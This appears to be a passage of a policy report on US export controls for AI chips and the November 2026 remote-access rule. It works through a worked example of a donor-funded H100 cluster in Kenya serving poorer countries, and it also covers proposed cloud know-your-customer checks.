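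- **The five added countries:** BIS's summary of the November rule gives the requirement and the reason for it, but no presumption in either direction. By contrast, it promises case-by-case review for licences under the remote access control.

A donor planning a project in Indonesia or Brazil should therefore allow for a long wait and a possible refusal.

### How many of the poorest countries need a licence?

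The UN listed 44 least developed countries in early 2026. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* assigns them to country groups as follows.

| Position under the US chip rules | Least developed countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In D:5 | Afghanistan, Burma (Myanmar), Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan | 9 |
| In D:1 or D:4 but not D:5 | Cambodia, Laos, Yemen | 3 |
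| No destination licence | All others, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Malawi, Mozambique, Nepal, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia | 32 |

Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to leave the UN list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026. If all three left on time, 41 countries remain on the list, and shipping chips to 11 of them requires a US export licence.

Nearly three quarters of the least developed countries can therefore import H100s without a destination licence. So can many poor countries that are not on the UN list, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. In Africa, the licence requirement applies to nine of 54 countries: six of the nine D:5 countries in the table, plus Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe. Outside Africa, it also applies to Pakistan and Vietnam, which are in other D groups and have large populations and many programmers.

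These figures show that US export controls do not generally keep advanced chips from poor countries. But the countries treated most strictly include some of those furthest from having any AI capacity of their own. Nine of the 22 countries in D:5 are least developed countries, and they have roughly 300 million people, about a quarter of the population of all least developed countries. Much of the list therefore consists of very poor states with recent or continuing conflicts, though people in the chip trade tend to treat it as shorthand for China and Russia.

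D:5 lists countries under arms embargoes, which the State Department decides on because of civil wars, coups, human rights abuses or UN sanctions. None of the decisions on the nine countries had anything to do with computing. When BIS widened its chip controls in 2023, it used this existing list because it was convenient and covered the countries BIS was worried about, but the list also included several that BIS may hardly have considered.

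The State Department's list overrides BIS's wherever the two differ, under a note to the country table. A change in diplomatic relations can therefore affect a country's access to chips as a side effect, as two recent cases show.

Cambodia came off the embargo list in November 2025. The State Department credited Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including cooperation with the United States on defence and crime, according to Holland & Knight's *From Denial To Due Diligence* (2026). Chips shipped to Cambodia still need a licence because the country is also in D:1, but the D:5 presumption of denial no longer applies. The headquarters rule also no longer applies to Cambodian companies buying chips for use in other countries.

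Ethiopia gained more when the State Department ended, on 11 May 2026, the embargo it had imposed in 2021 over the war in the north of the country. It gave no public explanation. Since Ethiopia is in none of the D groups, a university in Addis Ababa can now receive H100s without a destination licence. The State Department announced the change on its website and promised a formal rule later, but the note to BIS's table refers to notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. A cautious supplier would want to see that notice before shipping.

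A coup or a civil war could also put one of the 32 countries under an embargo halfway through a five-year project. The machines already there could stay, but sending replacement chips or transferring the existing machines to a new owner would require a licence, and applications would face a presumption of denial.

### Why China has an easier route than the Congo

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its license review policy for China and Macau, which are both in D:5. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to export chips there if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 as an example, and the H100 is also within both limits. The B300, at up to 60,000 TPP, is far above the TPP limit.

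The exporter must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that the exports will not make American customers wait longer. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country, and the recipient must screen its remote users. If the exporter cannot certify all of these conditions, the presumption of denial applies again.

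All other applications for D:5 countries remain under a presumption of denial. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes indicates an easier standard for them. A company in Shanghai that wants a thousand H100s can have its application considered on the merits, while a university in Kinshasa that wants the same chips would probably be refused. This is true even if the university offers the same laboratory tests and screening, and even though its order would be far too small to delay any American customer, because case-by-case review is open only to end-users in China and Macau.

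Case-by-case review can still end in refusal for China, and this route covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kenya. But the difference in treatment is hard to justify by the danger involved. BIS says it controls these chips to keep advanced AI from foreign military and intelligence services that could use it for weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks. Of the countries in D:5, China is by far the most able to use AI in these ways, while the Central African Republic has almost no ability to do so.

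BIS justifies easing the policy for China by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but it gives no reason for leaving out the other countries. The most likely reason is commercial interest. Nvidia wanted to sell to China and had a strong incentive to press for a change, but no company had a similar incentive for Haiti, which is a much smaller market.

The strict policy has a better defence than the one BIS offers. Sudan and eastern Congo have active wars, and governments there may be unable to protect a data centre or stop an official from selling its chips. The chips could end up in China without any of the tests or limits that apply to licensed sales. But these are reasons to examine each project carefully, which is what case-by-case review is for. They would be weak reasons to refuse a small cluster at a well-guarded hospital in Port-au-Prince under foreign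 management, if one existed.

In the same January rule, BIS showed that it can target a narrower set of places. Applicants have to list remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, none of which is a least developed country.

The presumption can also deter companies from applying. BIS expected its new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. A supplier that might make a modest profit on one donated cluster has little reason to pay lawyers for an application it will probably lose. Few refusals for Congo or Somalia would therefore be poor evidence that the rule has no effect there.

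### American and local owners in the five added countries

The licence requirement for shipping chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle.

The exemption has no equivalent for public bodies, universities or non-profit projects. A locally owned public cluster in Brazil therefore needs a licence, whereas Amazon or Microsoft can bring the same chips into a data centre in the same city without one. The licence is required no matter who pays. If an American foundation bought H100s for a Brazilian university, the supplier would still need a licence because the university would be the recipient.

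The same licence requirement applies to transfers within a country, which could obstruct the donation of used chips, a cheap form of sharing. Cloud companies will want to replace their H100s with newer chips over the next few years. If an American company gave its old machines in São Paulo to a public university, it would be transferring them to a new user within Brazil. On a plain reading of the rules, it would need a licence for the gift, even though it needed none to import the machines.

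Gayed approves of the exemption because it favours American companies over foreign competitors. There is also a security argument for it: US authorities can fine an American company, inspect its records and prosecute its managers, so they have less need to check each shipment in advance. This is a reasonable argument for treating Microsoft differently from an unknown trading company in Singapore, but a weaker one for treating it differently from a federal university in Brazil, which has a public budget, a known address and no obvious reason to resell its computers.

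The export rules push these countries towards renting computing power from American companies. Renting may well be the quickest way to give researchers access, but it does not meet a government's request for a national data centre, which is a typical feature of tier 2 in Guterres's scale.

### The example cluster in Kenya, Brazil and the Congo

To ship H100s to **Kenya**, the supplier first classifies the chip, which is in class 3A090. It then checks the destination. Kenya is in no D group and is not one of the five added countries. The buyer is a consortium of Kenyan universities with no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, so the shipment needs no licence based on destination or headquarters. The supplier still has to check the people and organisations involved against US sanctions and blacklists, and ask whether the chips will have a prohibited use. That check includes use through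 remote access, since three of the six countries using the cluster (Sudan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) are in D:5. But logins by researchers in those three countries do not by themselves turn a shipment to Nairobi into an export to those countries.

**In Brazil,** the chips and the intended users are the same, but a consortium of Brazilian universities owns the cluster. The supplier needs a licence, and BIS's summary includes no assurance about how officials will treat the application. Before 19 November 2026, it could have shipped the chips without one. If a US-headquartered cloud company owned and operated the machines instead, the exporter would only have to file its monthly reports.

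A supplier shipping chips to the **Democratic Republic of the Congo** needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. Using an American operator would not change this, because the exemption for US companies is limited to the five added countries. The destination rule depends on the power of each chip and has no minimum quantity, so a single H100 for a laboratory in Kinshasa needs a licence just as a thousand would.

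| Location of the cluster | Local public owner | US-headquartered owner |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No licence | No licence |
| Brazil | Licence | No licence; monthly reports by the exporter |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |
| China, for comparison | Licence; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | The same |

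A donor that wants to serve Congolese researchers would therefore do much better to put the machines in Nairobi and pay for a good internet connection. Whether this works depends on the rules on remote access.

### Diversion, and the objection to the five-country list

BIS justifies the new requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. Diversion means that a chip goes to a legitimate-looking buyer and then to someone who could not have bought it directly. The general problem is real, since Epoch AI estimates far more smuggling into China than a few dishonest dealers could carry out. Stan reports that US officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

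The evidence for these five countries is much thinner. As Bureaucracy Times objects in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), BIS gives no country-by-country account of diversion and does not show how much new licences would achieve beyond better enforcement of the existing rules. The rule does not mention Megaspeed as a reason. Singapore and Malaysia are at least large hubs for chip trading and data centres, so a smuggler could hide there easily. Brazil is on the other side of the world from the other four, and its inclusion needs more explanation than it has received.

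BIS may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing informants or spoiling an investigation, which would be a fair reason for some secrecy. But secrecy also means that governments on the list cannot tell what they would have to fix to get off it, and other governments cannot tell how close they are to being added.

The second problem matters more for poorer countries. If the new licences work, smugglers will look for countries they can ship through without one, and these now include most of Africa. A sudden rise in chip imports to Kenya or Ghana, even for honest reasons, could look like the pattern that worried BIS in Southeast Asia. The Secretary of Commerce could then extend the licence requirement to either country without waiting for Congress. BIS also lists import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences for countries that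 tolerate evasion.

Malaysia's response suggests how much a government will do to avoid this. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and within days of the rule it announced that its data centres must comply with the American requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Analysts warned that closer scrutiny could still slow the industry. Kenya has much less to lose, but also far fewer officials available to track chips. The consortium could help them by keeping a list of serial numbers and letting an outside inspector count the machines once a year.

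## Renting computing power from abroad under the November 2026 US rule

A university in Kinshasa would probably fail to get a US licence for a single H100, but it can rent hundreds of them in Nairobi over the internet without a licence. Until November 2026, US export rules set no general limit on such rentals. They now require a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), about 758 H100s, to customers from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. One Congolese university is very unlikely to need that much. But a donor programme that serves institutions in several of these countries from one cluster could reach the limit, and would reach it much sooner under some ways of counting shared machines.

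### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporting means sending goods, software or technology to someone abroad, and a customer who rents a processor receives none of these, only the results of their own calculations. BIS similarly considered that letting foreigners remotely run software on American servers was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

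The first opinion predates the widespread use of GPUs in AI. It became much more important in October 2022, when BIS began to restrict advanced AI chips, because a company in Shanghai that could not buy H100s could still rent them in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that Chinese AI firms were legally renting such chips abroad and that a US agency was mapping the practice. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

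Universities in Khartoum and Port-au-Prince could use the same opening, and they had fewer alternatives than a Chinese company, which could also buy Chinese chips. The one earlier restriction hardly affected a crop-disease project. In May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for D:5 customers with a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose.

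Some members of Congress doubted that BIS could go further under existing law, which is about exporting items, not using them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over access to controlled items through a network. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The House passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse again if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

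### How § 744.24 works

BIS went ahead without the bill, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the new § 744.24 of its regulations, it still controls the movement of chips, over which it has clear authority, but the need for a licence depends on whom the receiving data centre will serve. Lawyers call this an end-use control. A licence is necessary if all of the following are true:

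1. Someone exports or reexports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide computing power to certain customers.
3. Those customers have their headquarters in D:5 or Macau, or have an ultimate parent company with its headquarters there.
4. The computing power for those customers exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

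The rule depends on where a data centre's customers come from, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. That would exempt a cluster in Nairobi regardless of where its customers came from.

A Congolese university that uses donated cloud credits on machines in Virginia appears to be outside § 744.24, however many chips it rents. The section requires a licence only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located", but its stated aim is to control the use of computing power in foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate access like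 the university's too.

**Knowledge.** In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The donor's publicity for the example cluster would name Sudan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so its supplier would know to expect D:5 customers. It would still have to find out how much of the cluster they would get.

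**Headquarters.** The test depends on where the customer's organisation is headquartered, not where the user is. A Sudanese doctoral student working on a University of Nairobi project uses a Kenyan institution's allocation. A hospital in Port-au-Prince that belongs to a Swiss charity would presumably count as Swiss, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Nairobi counts as Chinese. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so if a Kenyan start-up rented 300 chips and resold time on them to a bank in Khartoum, the bank's share would count.

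The control covers the advanced chips in class 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Under the usual *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product can be exempt from US rules if only a small part of its value is controlled American content. According to Morrison Foerster, this control has no *de minimis* level, so server makers cannot use that exemption.

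**Changes of use.** If the consortium gives D:5 institutions a small share at first and raises it above the limit two years later, BIS treats the increase as a new transfer, although the machines have not moved. The consortium would need a licence before making the change, even if it had no part in the original export. The supplier would not be responsible for a change it had no reason to expect, but it may well ask for a written promise in the sales contract.

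The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to decide which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is very valuable to large Chinese internet companies. BIS's summary lists no similar exemption for teaching, medical research or weather forecasting, which also pose no obvious threat and are much closer to what poorer countries want computing power for.

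BIS will review applications case by case. This is far better for applicants than the presumption of denial for shipping chips to the same customers, though nobody yet knows how generous BIS will be.

**Deadlines.** A data centre that was already above the limit before the rule came out has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving these customers. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". It is surprising that BIS doesn't call the continued service a violation. This is probably because a data centre that carries on as before has neither received a chip nor changed its use, so BIS's main hold over it is the supply of new chips. A separate clause gives qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

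The rule also makes both exporters and data centres responsible for "robust due diligence on their customers". This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, which is broader than the headquarters test. If a Chinese investor owned a fifth of a Nigerian start-up, the consortium would have to look into the investor's role, even though the start-up might well count as simply Nigerian. A public university in Kinshasa is easier to classify. The consortium also needs to keep a running total of the computing power it provides to D:5 customers, which an ordinary identity check would not produce.

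### The limit in chips

The faster H100 has a TPP of 15,832 before rounding, so at most 757 of them stay under 12 million. These H100s normally come in servers of eight, so the practical maximum is 94 full servers.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100, slower plug-in card | about 12,100 | about 990 |
| H100, faster version, or H200 | about 15,800 | 757 |
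| B300 | up to 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, each with a TPP of about 4.3 million, so up to two racks fit within the limit. In January 2026, Nvidia announced two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, the generation after the B300, with a higher speed for inference than for training. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has a TPP of about 10 million at the training speed and 14 million at the inference speed, so a single rack might exceed the limit.

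A fixed limit therefore gets tighter as chips improve. If the consortium replaced 500 H100s with 500 B300s a few years from now, the available TPP would rise from 7.9 million to 30 million, even with the same number of users. BIS may intend this, because faster chips can train more capable models. But what counts as a large machine is also changing, and donors will find it increasingly hard to buy even a few new chips without exceeding the limit. For the next few years, second-hand H100s may be the easier choice for a cluster that serves D:5 countries.

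### The example cluster

If the consortium sets aside 500 of its 1,000 H100s for institutions in Sudan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the total is about 7.9 million TPP, and § 744.24 requires no licence. If it sets aside 800, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, and the rule requires one. Half the cluster would be a natural share for three of the six countries, so the consortium could run the programme as planned with more than 250 chips to spare under the limit.

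The licence requirement covers chips for any data centre that exceeds the limit on computing power for D:5 customers, including chips that other customers use. On a plain reading, a supplier that knew of the plan to use 800 chips for D:5 customers would need a licence for the whole thousand, including the 200 reserved for Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. It would also need one for later deliveries, such as replacements for broken servers. The consortium should therefore stay well below the limit, perhaps at 700 chips.

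These figures assume that the consortium gives each group of users its own chips. University clusters seldom work like this.

### Counting shared machines

Researchers normally submit jobs to a shared queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough chips are free. A Sudanese university might therefore use 900 chips on Sunday night and none for the rest of the week. TPP measures chip speed without counting how long the chips are used, so the university's share is not obvious.

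Counting every chip that D:5 users can reach would give all 1,000, or 15.8 million TPP, even if they rarely ran anything. Counting the most they use at any moment would give 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. Averaging their use over the week would give a far lower figure. BIS refers to providing "access to a significant volume of computing power", and the word "access" supports the first, strictest count, although an official could reasonably choose one of the others.

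Under either of the stricter counts, a D:5 university that used 800 chips for one hour would be over the limit, while one that used 700 chips all year would be under it, despite doing more than 7,000 times as much computing. If the worry is about training advanced models, total computing matters more than the speed in any one hour. However, a limit on speed is easier to check and leaves less room for a customer to understate how long it used the machines.

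The consortium can solve most of this problem itself. Scheduling software can restrict a group of accounts to part of a cluster, so an administrator could limit all D:5 institutions to the same 700 chips and keep the logs. Their total would then be about 11.1 million TPP under even the strictest count. The drawback is that the other 300 chips might sit idle while a Haitian team waits in the queue.

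It is also unclear whether each customer has its own limit. BIS refers in one passage to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in D:5 or Macau, but elsewhere to "companies". Suppose the 800 chips are divided among a Sudanese university with 300, a Congolese university with 300 and a Haitian one with 200. If each has its own limit, the largest share is 4.7 million TPP and none of them is close to the limit, but if they share one limit, their combined 12.7 million TPP counts towards it.

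Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which makes most sense if the limit applies to these customers' combined total. BIS has a good reason to prefer this reading, since a Chinese developer could otherwise divide its work among several companies. But it could be hard on small customers of commercial data centres. If a data centre in Frankfurt already provided 11.9 million TPP to Chinese companies, a Haitian hospital that wanted two servers with 16 H100s in total would take it over the limit. The provider would then have to apply for a licence, turn the hospital away, or reduce what it sells to a much more profitable customer. It would probably turn the hospital away, although the hospital poses no danger and would use about 2% of the limit.

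### Universities, public bodies and finished models

The difference between "entity" and "company" also matters for universities and ministries. A university is an entity but not normally a company, and a ministry of health is not a company at all. If § 744.24 applied only to companies, the example cluster could give all its chips to public universities in Sudan, Haiti and the Congo. A cautious donor should not count on this, because BIS uses "entity" where it sets out the new control most fully, and Wiley uses the same word. Exempting all public bodies would also exempt Chinese state laboratories, which BIS can hardly have intended.

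It is also unclear whether the rule covers people who never run their own programs. A clinic in Goma, for example, might send questions to a medical chatbot on the Nairobi cluster. The clinic has access to a finished model and, in a sense, to the chips behind it. BIS wants to stop D:5 customers from using computing power to run advanced models as well as train them, so it could perhaps count this as giving the clinic computing power. But if it counted every chatbot user this way, an AI company would have to find out where all its users' employers are headquartered. The rule more plausibly concerns customers who decide what the chips do, and BIS could say so in the final version.

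### Linking regional clusters

Small clusters often stand idle at some times and have long queues at others, so their owners have good reason to connect them. Section 744.24 adds up the computing power of linked data centres, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

Suppose a donor pays for a second cluster of 1,000 H100s in Ghana, and the Kenyan and Ghanaian clusters each reserve 400 chips for D:5 institutions. Each cluster provides those institutions with about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit. If the clusters begin passing jobs to each other automatically, they could count as linked, with a combined total of 12.7 million TPP. Even without any new chips or users, the link could amount to a change of use that needs a licence.

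Two universities should not count as running a unified whole just because researchers can log in to both with the same password, or because each keeps a backup copy of the other's data. They come much closer if they move jobs to whichever site has free chips. Many ordinary arrangements fall in between, such as a Kenyan administrator occasionally asking a Ghanaian colleague to run a job, and the description alone does not make clear whether they count.

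A link to a commercial cloud may be riskier. Some universities send work to a cloud provider when their own machines are full. If the provider's data centre also serves large Chinese customers, a close enough link might add those customers' computing power to the consortium's total. The consortium cannot know how much that is, because providers do not publish it. It could avoid the problem by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting overflow jobs by hand, or by asking the provider to confirm in writing that it does not regard the sites as linked.

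This part of the rule gives donors a reason to build separate national clusters even where a shared regional one would be cheaper. They can keep most of the benefit of sharing by linking only the chips that serve countries outside D:5. Sudanese and Congolese researchers would then still have access, but only to the least flexible part of the system.

### A rule for China that covers the Congo

The rule is aimed mainly at China. Stan describes it as a move to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through other countries, and Kurland (2026) also presents it as a restriction on China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, a discussion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But BIS refers to "countries of concern" and uses the D:5 list, so the rule also covers the nine least developed countries on that list.

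BIS gives a reasonable explanation for regulating remote access. It wants its protections to match those on physical shipments, because a ban on selling a chip achieves little if the same customer can rent it elsewhere. It names weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms as dangers. On these grounds, a developer renting thousands of chips is a serious concern, and the limit is a sensible way to leave smaller customers alone.

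As with shipping, these reasons hardly apply to the poorest countries on the list. Disinformation is the most plausible risk in a country such as Sudan, where both sides in the war have an interest in spreading it, but producing false posts with an existing model takes only a few chips, and the rule allows hundreds. The 12 million TPP limit is suited to stopping large-scale training, which no institution in the nine countries is close to attempting. If BIS had used the eight-place list of remote users from its January 2026 rule in § 744.24, it would have kept the restriction on China without applying it to the Congo.

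The remote access rule is permissive compared with the rule on shipping, however, and its direct harm is small. Renting 757 H100s for a year would cost between $13 million and $20 million at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, a common price in 2025. Few universities in low-income countries could pay this, and fewer could find enough researchers to use that many chips fully. A Congolese team that wanted to adapt a language model to Lingala might need eight chips for a week.

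The rule is likely to cause more trouble through how providers respond to it. Checking a customer's headquarters, parent company and owners costs about the same whether the customer wants two servers or two hundred. A provider that expects little revenue from South Sudan may decide that the cheapest way to comply is to refuse all customers from D:5 countries. The rule does not require this, and a provider with no large D:5 customers has no good reason to refuse them all. The example cluster has an advantage because its staff would know all the member institutions and would have set up the programme to serve them.

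### Objections and comments

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve the "interim final" form for emergencies, and Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for some time. A long consultation would have given those companies months to sign new contracts, which is a case for acting quickly. But skipping it also meant that universities, development banks and governments in poorer countries had no chance to point out side effects before the rule took effect.

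Morrison Foerster's main legal objection is that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given D:5 companies remote access. Operators could rely on BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, and in May 2026 BIS assured bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they could continue their existing activities. If BIS now believes some of those arrangements were unlawful, companies have reason to complain. A university cluster that served a few Sudanese researchers is unlikely to be a target, but its lawyers may still hesitate to trust the next informal assurance.

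The firm also suggests that industry consider commenting on the limit itself and on the method of adding up linked data centres. Before comments close on 19 January 2027, a university consortium or a UN agency could ask BIS how it counts time on a shared queue, whether customers have separate limits, and which links between clusters matter. It could also propose an exemption for small users, such as any public university or hospital outside China that uses less than 1 million TPP (about 63 H100s). With that exemption, the data centre in Frankfurt could accept the Haitian hospital without giving its Chinese customers any more chips.

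## Identity checks on cloud customers

A Sudanese university may use hundreds of the example cluster's chips without anyone needing a US licence, but its researchers still need accounts. The consortium has to know who they are, partly because the remote access rule of November 2026 requires due diligence on customers' headquarters and owners. Banks have carried out know-your-customer (KYC) checks for decades. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud providers in general to do similar checks, but it does not appear to have made this law.

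An export licence is government permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter has to wait for it. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the cloud provider collects information about the customer, compares it with documents or databases, and decides whether to open the account. No official has to approve the customer, so the process can take minutes if the documents are in order. But a rejected customer has less protection. They may get only a form email, whereas an exporter who is refused a licence gets reasons and can appeal.

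### The US proposal of January 2024

The proposal began as a measure against hacking. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. Some went through foreign resellers, who buy cloud time and resell it, often without recording who their customers are. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. The Department of Commerce (2021) asked for comments that September and received 21. According to the comments, providers had no standard set of customer data but normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

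President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added rules on AI in October 2023. His administration worried that foreigners could rent American chips to train large models that help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a single regulation to carry out both this order and the earlier one.

The draft covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means renting processors, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It includes free and trial offers, so donated cloud credits count. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot is not an IaaS customer. The November 2026 rule is less clear on this point.

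Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- for an organisation, the country under whose laws it exists and the names of its beneficial owners

Once the account was open, the provider would also record the IP address, date and time of each login. A beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. The provider would check the identities of foreign customers and beneficial owners through documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners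 were American, the provider would only have to establish that fact.

BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Financial rules are stricter. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes proposed checks for issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). These checks closely follow the rules for banks and require a date of birth and an identification number. The cloud proposal would therefore have been easier to meet for people with few identity documents, at least in principle.

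The provider would largely decide how to treat a customer it could not verify. It could refuse the account, open it with restrictions and extra monitoring, or close it later. It would have to write down its procedure for each case, including how genuine customers could correct mistakes, but BIS would not tell it how long to give customers to verify their identity.

### Resellers, training reports and country-wide measures

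The draft's term "foreign reseller" covers any foreign person who opens an account to provide the service to a third party, whether or not the third party pays. A Kenyan consortium could therefore qualify by sharing cloud credits from Amazon with a university in Khartoum. The consortium would then need its own written identification programme, which Amazon would have to certify to the Commerce Department every year, supplying a copy within ten days of a request. If the consortium failed to correct a known problem, Amazon would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

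BIS estimated that a provider would spend an average of 274 hours setting up its identification programme and 91 hours a year maintaining it. Instructing foreign resellers and handling their reports would take another 184 hours. This is little work for Amazon as a whole, but it gives its staff good reason to prefer one large reseller in Johannesburg to a dozen university consortiums.

The draft does not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Kenyan customer might therefore face different checks depending on whether it signed with a parent company in Seattle or its subsidiary in Cape Town, even for identical machines.

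Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Within 15 days of learning about such a project, the provider would send the Commerce Department the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the model's weights. BIS put off setting the exact technical conditions, which could include an amount of training compute. A team adapting a small language model would presumably not meet them.

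A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting abuse, but it would still have to report training runs. BIS could also exempt particular types of account or customer. It could have used this power to treat universities more lightly, but the draft contains no exemption for them.

The "special measures" went beyond identity checks. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreigner, or for everyone in a country where a significant number of people used or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks. A ban could last a year, and the Secretary could renew it. The Secretary would have to consider whether the country had a treaty with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases. Of the six countries that would use the example cluster, only Nigeria appears to have one. The Secretary would also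 have to consider the harm to legitimate business, but a university could still lose its account because of what other people in its country had done.

### Where the proposal stands

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed but not enacted. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. American cloud providers may well check their customers for commercial reasons or to comply with sanctions, but they have no general duty to follow the draft's procedure.

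The draft also lost part of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. Both the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify customers came from that order. The basic identity checks come from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so the Commerce Department could finalise them more easily than the rest if it returns to the subject.

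This would roughly match the advice of Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They called the customer checks an important step despite their limitations, but recommended delaying the AI reports until American allies had agreed to complementary rules. Otherwise, a developer wanting to avoid a report could rent chips from a provider in another country.

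Industry was less supportive. The technology think tank ITIF agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Some comments from 2021 suggest this might be because skilled attackers know how to pass an identity check. A criminal with a stolen passport and a working credit card may look more convincing to a provider than an honest researcher with an expired passport and no card.

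### Egan and Heim's alternative: checking only the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published three months before the draft, proposed checking far fewer customers much more thoroughly. The scheme would apply only to customers whose total use of computing power reached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting this threshold at the level used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly.

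Cloud providers charge by the hour and know which chips each customer uses, so they can calculate a customer's total computing use without looking at its code or data. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50% and then 80% of the threshold. It would have to complete the checks before the customer crossed the threshold, or cut off access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use either very little computing power or an enormous amount.

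Above the threshold, the checks would be stricter than in the government's draft. The provider would ask for proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the purpose of the work. For each beneficial owner it would collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those on a US blacklist or those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

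This arrangement would suit the example cluster well, because none of the ordinary users in the six countries would have to prove anything. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An institution running 100 of the cluster's H100s continuously at 40% of their peak speed would need about 16 years to reach that total.

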